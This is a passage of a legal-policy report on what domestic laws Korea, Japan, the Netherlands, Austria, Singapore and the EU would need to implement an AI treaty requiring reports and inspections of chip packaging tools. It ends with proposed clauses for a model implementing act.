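Austria's government sent the Additional Protocol to parliament in November 2000 (Austrian Parliament, *Zusatzprotokoll zum Übereinkommen*, 2000). The protocol took effect in 2004, almost nine years before the new Safeguards Act. Austrian companies could still be required to report in the meantime, because Austria had an older safeguards law and the Euratom rules applied directly. Part of the new act was constitutional law, and the upper house gave its consent on 7 February 2013, eight days after the lower house passed the bill (Austrian Parliament,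 2013).

The other states also took different lengths of time to bring the Additional Protocol into force after signing it. Japan signed in December 1998 and took one year, while Singapore signed in September 2005 and took two and a half years. Korea signed in June 1999 and took until February 2004.

These dates suggest that a new reporting law realistically takes two to three years if the government starts promptly. A government can also pass the law before the treaty takes effect. Japan amended its nuclear law in 1997 for the treaty that bans nuclear tests, and CISTEC reports that the amendment has still not taken effect because that treaty has not entered into force.

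### Where the comparison with packaging tools breaks down

The chemical and nuclear laws could refer to lists that governments had already negotiated. Singapore's act copies the convention's schedules, and Japan's cabinet defines its groups of chemicals in line with the convention. There is no agreed list of packaging tools, even in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

A list of tools would also be harder to keep current than a list of chemicals. Singapore's act records only one order changing its schedules, which added new nerve agents and related chemicals in June 2020. Japan has changed its controls on chipmaking equipment several times since 2023. If every member had to consent to each change, a treaty's list could become outdated, but parliaments might worry about leaving changes to a technical committee.

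There is also no international agency to receive reports on packaging tools. The OPCW and the IAEA employ inspectors, have procedures for handling confidential data and can ask states about discrepancies. Without such a body, a law that permits disclosure to "the treaty body" would have little effect, and chipmakers could reasonably ask who would protect the layout of their production lines.

The reports would also differ, because a chemical company mainly reports on its own plant, while a toolmaker would have to report on machines that belong to its customers. The Additional Protocol's export reports are closer, because they name the place in another country where the buyer intends to use the equipment. But the exporting state doesn't have to keep track of the equipment after that. To keep track of every bonder, a treaty would probably need reports from chip plants as well as toolmakers.

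Earlier treaties have no close counterpart to a duty to report service visits. The Additional Protocol covers making and exporting equipment but not repairing it, and there is little reason for the chemical convention to require reports on who maintained a reactor vessel. A bonder's abilities can change after delivery if an engineer installs an upgrade, so an export report could become inaccurate even if the machine never moved. Negotiators who wanted the dates of visits and the work done would have to draft a new reporting duty.

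## What new law a treaty would need in each state

If a treaty required governments to report packaging tools, Japan, Austria and Singapore could probably start collecting reports on future exports under existing laws. All five states would need new statutes to admit foreign inspectors and to cover machines toolmakers sell at home. Most would also need a new statute to send a company's data to a treaty body. The European Union would have to take part too, because it controls most of the Netherlands' and Austria's export policy.

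The articles cited below come from the five constitutions and the EU treaties. Anyone drafting a bill would need to check them against the current official texts.

### How a treaty comes to bind a company

Singapore's constitution has no article on how treaties become law. The government can ratify a treaty without a vote, but the courts give it no effect on companies until Parliament has put it into an Act. Article 38 gives the legislature the power to make law, so ratification alone could not oblige ASMPT to report anything. But Parliament does not always have to pass a new Act, because an existing one may already let a minister make the regulations the treaty requires.

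In Korea, Article 6(1) of the constitution gives a properly concluded treaty the same effect as domestic law. The president ratifies treaties, but Article 60(1) requires the National Assembly's consent for several kinds, including those that restrict sovereignty or concern legislative matters. A treaty that sent foreign inspectors into Korean plants would almost certainly need that consent. Article 37(2) lets the state restrict people's freedoms only by an Act, and Article 12(1) requires an Act for punishment.

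Korea's Constitutional Court accepted in 1998 that the agreement founding the World Trade Organization could increase a criminal penalty, just as an Act could. An AI treaty might therefore be enough on its own to support a penalty against Hanmi, but negotiators are unlikely to agree on an amount in won, so the National Assembly would still have to set it.

Japan's Cabinet concludes treaties under Article 73 of the constitution, with the Diet's approval. If the two houses disagree, or the upper house does not decide within 30 days, the lower house's decision stands under Article 61. Article 98(2) requires Japan to observe its treaties faithfully, and Japanese lawyers generally rank them above ordinary Acts. But Article 73 forbids the Cabinet to create penalties by order unless an Act authorises them. Japanese governments usually ensure that domestic law covers a treaty's duties before they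 ratify it, so the Diet would probably receive the treaty and an implementing bill together.

The Dutch constitution is the most open to treaties. Article 91 requires parliament to approve a treaty, but the approval can be tacit. Under Articles 93 and 94, a published treaty provision whose content makes it "binding on all persons" applies to people directly and overrides any conflicting Dutch statute. However, Article 89 allows a decree to carry penalties only if it is based on an Act that sets them.

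Article 50 of Austria's constitution requires the lower house, the Nationalrat, to approve political treaties and treaties that change or add to existing statutes. When approving a treaty, the Nationalrat can decide that Austria will carry it out by passing laws, in which case the treaty itself creates no duties for companies. Even without that decision, Article 18 allows officials to act only on the basis of law, so a vague treaty clause would not support an order to EV Group.

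Whether a Dutch court can apply a treaty directly to a company depends as much on the treaty's wording as on the constitution. Arms-control treaties usually require each state to "ensure" a result or "adopt measures" to achieve it. A court cannot apply such a clause to Besi, because it does not specify what Besi must report, to which office or by when. Negotiators could write a clause addressed to companies, and a Dutch court might then apply it directly, but a company would not risk a fine until an Act set one.

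All five legal systems restrict retroactive punishment, but requiring a company to report machines it sold before the treaty would not necessarily count as such punishment. The company would be punishable for refusing to report now, and its earlier sale would remain lawful.

### Whether the EU would have to join

Article 3 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives the EU exclusive competence over trade policy, so member states may make binding rules in that field only if the EU authorises them or if they are carrying out EU law. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security solely to each member state. A report on exported bonders concerns both trade and security, so one treaty seems to give the power to require it to the EU and the other to the member state.

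The European Court of Justice dealt with this conflict in *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995). Germany had refused to license the export of an industrial furnace to Libya for security and foreign policy reasons. The court decided that limits on exporting goods with possible military uses belong to trade policy, and so to the exclusive competence of the European Community, as the EU's trading arm was then called. A security purpose did not take a restriction out of trade policy. Germany could still refuse the licence, however, because the Community's export rules let member states restrict exports on public security grounds.

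On the same day, the court decided Leifer, a criminal case about unlicensed exports of chemical plant and materials to Iraq. It accepted that a state could require exporters to prove that their goods were for civilian use, and could punish those who broke the rules, as long as its measures were proportionate. Together, the two judgments leave member states considerable practical control over security exports, but only as far as EU law permits.

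EU legislation took some time to reflect this. The first EU dual-use regulation, from 1994, still treated the content of the control lists as a strategic matter for member states. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* replaced it in 2000, using the trade-policy article as its legal basis, and included the lists in the regulation. National authorities still decided individual licences, but within the common trade policy. *A Common European Export Policy for Defence and Dual-Use Items?* (2001) described security policy then as "a jealously guarded area of responsibility" of the member states.

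The Netherlands or Austria could require reports on packaging-tool exports to non-EU countries only if EU law allows it. The dual-use regulation's public-security clause allows bans and licences but doesn't expressly mention a general reporting duty. The Netherlands could plausibly argue that the regulation also allows a reporting duty because it is milder than a ban or licence, but that argument is untested. Austria's drafters were more cautious about reports on technical assistance, which their bill allows only where EU law provides for them.

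Article 346 TFEU would change little here. Its better-known provision lets a member state protect its essential security interests in producing and trading "arms, munitions and war material". A bonder is an industrial machine, even if it can make missile parts, so the Netherlands could not use that provision to remove bonders from EU trade policy.

Under the article's other part, no member state has to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. If the EU joined an AI treaty and passed rules to carry it out, the Dutch government could probably rely on this part to withhold details of bonders at a plant making chips for the Dutch armed forces. It would have a weak case for withholding records of ordinary commercial plants. Other parties to the treaty would want to know in advance how far EU states meant to use this exception.

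An AI treaty would also cover matters outside trade policy, such as inspections of chip plants inside the EU. *Opinion 1/94 of the Court of Justice* (1994) is a useful guide for those. The court explained that the Community gained exclusive power to make treaties on a subject only to the extent that it had made common rules on it, and that the power to pass such rules was not enough. The member states' share of an AI treaty could therefore shrink if the EU passed detailed rules on reporting chipmaking equipment within its own market, perhaps in a new Chips Act, because it might then gain exclusive power over that part of the treaty too.

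The EU could not join the Arms Trade Treaty, which is open only to states, although some of the treaty's provisions fall under the EU's exclusive competence, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2013)482* (2013) explains. The EU therefore had to authorise its members to ratify. The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 2 April 2013, according to the European Parliament's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2014). Parliament consented on 5 February 2014, and the Council, where member governments vote, authorised ratification on 3 March, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council authorises member states to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty* (2014). The Netherlands and Austria therefore could not ratify until 11 months after the text was adopted.

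The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 March 2014 authorising Member States to ratify* (2014) relies on the articles on trade policy and on the internal market. The same articles would suit an AI treaty, which would also cover both exports to non-EU countries and deliveries within the EU.

The safest arrangement would be for the EU, the Netherlands and Austria all to join, because the EU has power over exports and the two states are responsible for security, inspections and punishment. The EU could join alone if the treaty dealt only with exports to non-EU countries, but a treaty that also limited AI development or required plant inspections would go well beyond that. The Netherlands and Austria could join without the EU only if the EU authorised them, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty.

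### Passing company data to a treaty body

Sending a report abroad may be an offence even if collecting it is lawful. A treaty body might need only national totals for some purposes, but it would need customers' names to compare a toolmaker's deliveries with the machines in a particular plant, and those names are often trade secrets.

Korea has the strictest confidentiality rule. Article 9(2) of its Foreign Trade Act, in the 2016 translation, covers data that the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy requests in order to carry out a trade treaty. Anyone who obtains such data through their duties may not pass confidential business information to others, or use it for another purpose, unless the provider consents. Article 27 protects trade secrets that officials and staff of the trade-security agency learn through their work on strategic items, again unless the company consents. Both articles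 still existed under much the same titles in June 2022, according to the ministry's list, but their current wording needs checking.

Under the 2016 text of the Act, an official who breaks either rule by disclosing too much faces up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. Hanmi would face a lighter penalty for refusing to report under Article 48, paying at most 20 million won.

It isn't always clear whose consent the ministry would need. Article 9(2) refers to the provider of the information, so Hanmi could consent even if the data revealed the layout of a customer's plant. But Article 27 refers to the company's trade secrets, so if Hanmi's report contained an SK hynix secret, officials might have to ask SK hynix as well.

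The ministry could argue that consent is unnecessary if the treaty requires Korea to send the data. An approved treaty has the same force as the Foreign Trade Act, and a later or more specific rule normally prevails over an earlier or more general one. This argument is reasonable, but few officials would risk prison by relying on it, and a clause in a new Act would remove that risk.

The table compares the main rules.

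| Jurisdiction | Main secrecy rule | When data could go to a treaty body |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Articles 9(2) and 27 of the Foreign Trade Act | With consent, or if the treaty or a new Act overrides the rule |
| Japan | Article 100 of the National Public Service Act | No express permission for export reports |
| EU | Article 339 TFEU for EU staff; Article 12 of the customs code for customs data | Customs data may leave if the law in force requires or permits it |
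| Netherlands | Article 2:5 of the General Administrative Law Act | If a legal rule requires disclosure or an official's task makes it necessary |
| Austria | Secrecy rules in trade law and the freedom of information act | For licensing decisions and certain suspected transactions, to recipients the trade law allows |
| Singapore | Confidentiality rules in the two trade Acts | Under a prescribed agreement, at a foreign country's request |

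Under Japan's general rule, officials can go to prison for leaking secrets they learn through their work. Disclosure that a superior properly authorises for an official purpose may not count as a leak. According to Japanese Law Translation's text, the trade law's sharing rules cover only investment screening and limit the use of the data in foreign criminal trials. Disco could point out that export reports have no such safeguard.

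Dutch officials are in a better position because their secrecy rule allows disclosure that the law requires, and a sufficiently precise treaty clause might meet that condition. The EU's customs code would also apply to any data from customs declarations. It normally requires permission from whoever supplied confidential information, unless the law in force requires or permits disclosure. A treaty that the EU had joined would probably meet that exception.

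Austria abolished official secrecy as a general constitutional duty in September 2025, when its freedom of information act took effect, but this does not allow the economy ministry to hand over EV Group's customer list. The act still protects business secrets, and the public's right to request information from a ministry does not give the ministry power to send a complete file to an international organisation. The nuclear Safeguards Act would be a better model because it expressly permits such transfers.

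In Singapore, Parliament could solve part of the problem by adding international organisations to the general trade law's definition of a "foreign country".

### Korea: changes by notice and by Act

Korea could do the following in each way.

- **By listing tools.** If the trade ministry made bonders strategic items, each new foreign sale would need a permit. Since the 2024 amendment, the ministry has been able to list items under "multilateral export control cooperation equivalent" to the established regimes, as Asia Business Daily reported. A treaty group might qualify. Exporting a bonder without a permit could then bring up to five years in prison or a fine of three times its value.
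- **By decree or notice.** The ministry could require approval for exports under Article 11 and tell exporters to keep delivery and service records for five years. It could also try Article 46, which lets it order exporters to adjust the price, quantity or "other terms and conditions" of exports when a treaty requires this. Such an order might make Hanmi include a clause in future contracts obliging the buyer to report if it moves the machine.
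- **By statute.** Only the National Assembly could create a firm duty to report machines that toolmakers have already sold, deliveries inside Korea and routine service visits. It would also have to admit foreign inspectors, set a penalty for refusing an Article 9 request and allow disclosure without consent.

Article 46 has some advantages for the ministry, because the treaty need not concern trade and the maximum penalty for disobeying the order is the same as for an unlicensed export. But the ministry must hold a hearing before issuing the order, which may go no further than good order in trade requires. The article seems to be meant mainly for exporters who undercut one another or damage Korea's reputation, so a court might reject an attempt to use it to set up a reporting system.

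### Japan: changes by ordinance and by Act

- **By listing tools.** METI could add grinders and saws to the ministerial ordinance and attach reporting conditions to the licences.
- **By cabinet order or ministerial notice.** The Cabinet could require approval for exports of grinders in order to carry out a treaty, and permission for service work abroad. METI could also try to introduce regular reports under Article 55-8, as it has done for certain technologies.
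- **By statute.** The Diet would have to cover machines sold and used in Japan, give companies a clear duty to trace lost machines, admit foreign inspectors and permit METI to pass the reports on. It would also have to raise the fine for refusing to report.

Japan can impose criminal penalties under the cabinet-order route. Exporting without a treaty-based approval carries up to five years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen or both, and the fine can rise to five times the value of the goods. Providing a service without the required permission carries up to three years in prison. A company employee who exports or repairs a grinder without permission would face these penalties, but one who obtained the approval and then ignored a reporting condition would risk a much lighter penalty.

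The trade law also lets the Cabinet decide on the same kinds of export and service controls without a treaty in force, if Japan's own peace and security particularly require them. The Cabinet must then seek the Diet's approval within 20 days, or at the next session if the Diet is not sitting, and must end the measures if the Diet disapproves. This power would be better suited to an emergency than to a permanent register, but Japan could use it if treaty talks collapsed and the government still wanted control over the tools.

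### The Netherlands: changes in The Hague and Brussels

- **By listing tools.** The Dutch minister could add hybrid bonders to the national measure on chip equipment. After ratification, the European Commission could also add them to the EU's list. Article 17 of the dual-use regulation lets it change that list to match commitments under relevant treaties, without passing a new regulation.
- **By decree or ministerial order.** The minister could extend licensing to related software and technology and, within the limits of EU law, to technical assistance with unlisted machines. Licence conditions could require Besi to report deliveries and later moves.
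- **By statute.** The Dutch parliament or the EU would have to create regular reports on installed machines and on deliveries within the EU. A Dutch Act would also have to set the penalties, admit foreign inspectors and give officials clear authority to pass on Besi's records.

The Dutch and Austrian parliaments could leave much of the reporting duty to an EU regulation, which would bind Besi and EV Group directly and in the same words. That would avoid the argument about exclusive competence, but member states would still have to provide inspectors, courts and fines. EU legislation can also be slow. The Commission proposed the present dual-use regulation in September 2016, and the EU did not adopt it until May 2021.

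### Austria: changes by regulation and by Act

- **By listing tools.** Austria would follow any addition to the EU list. Its minister could also require licences for other goods to meet an international obligation, if EU law left room.
- **By ministerial regulation.** The minister could make EV Group report future exports to non-EU countries under § 19(2), provided the treaty counts as an obligation under § 4. If parliament passes the pending bill, he may also be able to require reports on some technical assistance.
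- **By statute.** Parliament would have to require regular reports on past sales and on machines delivered in Austria or elsewhere in the EU. It would also have to admit foreign inspectors, allow officials to send customers' names to the treaty body and set a penalty large enough to matter.

Austria's minister can already question EV Group about individual past sales under § 63. Parliament would therefore need to turn occasional questions into a regular reporting duty, a smaller change than Korea would have to make. Austria could use its Safeguards Act as the model for the chapter on foreign inspectors.

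### Singapore: changes by regulation and by Act

- **By listing tools.** The minister could make bonders strategic goods, so that exports and transit needed permits. Permit files would show few service visits, though.
- **By regulation.** The minister could require regular reports on bonders that enter or leave Singapore, with a substantial fine for failing to file them. The government could also prescribe the treaty as an agreement under which it may answer other countries' requests.
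- **By statute.** Parliament would have to cover machines that ASMPT ships from factories abroad or sells within Singapore. It would also have to create duties to report moves and service visits, admit foreign inspectors and allow reports to go straight to an international body.

Singapore would gain the most from a statute that covered companies headquartered there as well as exporters, because ASMPT can sell bonders that never pass through the country.

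### Whether lists and orders would be enough

The arguments for managing without new Acts are speed and precedent. Korea's ministry planned to bring its July 2026 list changes into force seven weeks after proposing them, whereas earlier implementing acts usually took two years or more. Ministries could start work while negotiators were still settling the treaty's details, and could change a threshold when toolmakers released a new model.

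Governments already share export information without such Acts. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a political agreement rather than a treaty, tell one another about certain licences they refuse and, twice a year, about exports of the most sensitive dual-use items. Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Austria are members. If an AI agreement covered only similar notices about new bonders, amended lists might be enough.

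Supporters of this approach could answer the objection about machines already in use. If spare parts, upgrades and software required licences, the ministry could use the applications to build a register of machines and their locations. States with chip plants could supply the rest by questioning the plants directly. The few important toolmakers want good relations with the officials who license their exports, so most would probably cooperate.

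Supporters of an implementing act would answer that such a register would be least complete for secret plants, which a verifier most needs to find. The operator of such a plant could stock up on parts before the controls began, or buy them from a dealer or a toolmaker's foreign subsidiary. An export law would also not cover a bonder that never left the country where it was made. Even if every toolmaker answered willingly, no ministry could use a list entry to bring foreign inspectors into a plant or to release officials from their duty of secrecy.

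An Act would also protect toolmakers better. When the legal basis for an order is doubtful, a toolmaker that complies may breach its contract with a chipmaker, and one that refuses may lose a licence. If the law plainly required the report, the toolmaker could tell its customer that it had to comply, and its competitors in the same state would have to report too. Other parties to the treaty would also trust the duty more if a minister could not remove it by publishing a new list.

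The two sides disagree mostly about how much the treaty would require. In Japan, Austria and Singapore, lists and orders are enough to require reports on future exports if the reports stay with the government, and perhaps enough for exchanging totals. Korea and the Netherlands could get some of the same information through licensing. The case for an Act is much stronger if the treaty requires customers' names, complete records of older machines, or visits by foreign inspectors. A verifier looking for an undeclared plant would need the names and records, and probably the visits.

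Governments could list the tools when they sign the treaty and pass the Acts later, before the first full declaration is due. The most urgent step would be to stop companies discarding old records, because five-year retention periods are already running out for important machines. Ministries could do part of this by order, and parliaments could cover the rest in a short Act passed before the full one.

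### Clauses for a model act

A model act for all five states would need at least the following clauses. The periods and numbers are suggestions, and negotiators would have to settle the final ones.

1. **Tools.** The act defines packaging tools by what they do and puts technical thresholds in a schedule. It includes upgrades that bring an older machine above a threshold. A minister may update the schedule when the treaty's members agree to a change, and parliament may reject the update within a fixed time.
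2. **Companies.** The duties apply to any toolmaker that the state incorporated or that has its headquarters there. They cover records of its subsidiaries that the toolmaker has the right or practical ability to obtain, unless the law where those records are kept forbids it. A company that relies on this exception must name the law and show that it asked for permission.
3. **First declaration.** Within six months, each toolmaker reports every tool it has delivered in the past ten years, at home and abroad. It gives the serial number, buyer, delivery site and last known location, and marks anything it doesn't know.
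4. **Regular reports.** The toolmaker reports new deliveries every three months. It reports a change of location within 30 days of learning of it.
5. **Service visits.** The quarterly report gives the date of each visit, the machine's serial number and the type of work, such as repair or upgrade. It leaves out engineers' names and process settings, which the treaty body doesn't need for counting machines.
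6. **Lost machines.** A toolmaker that has lost track of a tool must search its service and parts records and ask its last known customer. Customers inside the state must answer. In the sample case, the toolmaker would have to look for the fourth bonder but would not commit an offence if a foreign owner refused to reply.
7. **Records.** From the day the act passes, companies may not discard delivery, location or service records, even if the treaty is not yet in force. Afterwards they keep each record for as long as the machine is in use and for five years more.
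8. **Use of the data.** Officials may use the reports to check compliance with the treaty and to enforce this act. They may not use them for tax, competition policy or the benefit of domestic chipmakers.
9. **Transfer abroad.** The authority may send the reports to the treaty body without the company's consent, despite any secrecy rule that the act names. The treaty body must first have binding rules on storage, access and onward transfer. The state may withhold details of military sites, but must declare that it has done so, which prevents an unexplained gap from looking like a missing machine.
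10. **Inspections.** Inspectors from the treaty body may visit toolmakers and chip plants with a national official. They may count machines, read serial numbers and compare them with the company's records. The plant may cover process settings and unrelated equipment, and if it refuses entry, a court can issue a warrant quickly.
11. **Penalties.** A late report carries a modest fine that rises each day. A false report, or a deliberate refusal to report a machine, carries a fine of up to three times the machine's price, and managers who knowingly take part can go to prison. The company can appeal, but must preserve its records in the meantime.
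12. **Contracts and warnings.** A company that reports in good faith is not liable to its customer for breach of confidence under the state's own law. The authority may forbid it to warn a customer about a specific inquiry for up to 60 days, so that the owner of an undeclared plant has less time to move the machines.
13. **Start and end.** The duty to preserve records starts at once, and the reporting duties start when the treaty takes effect for the state. If the treaty ends or the state leaves it, reporting stops and the authority asks the treaty body to return or destroy the company's data.
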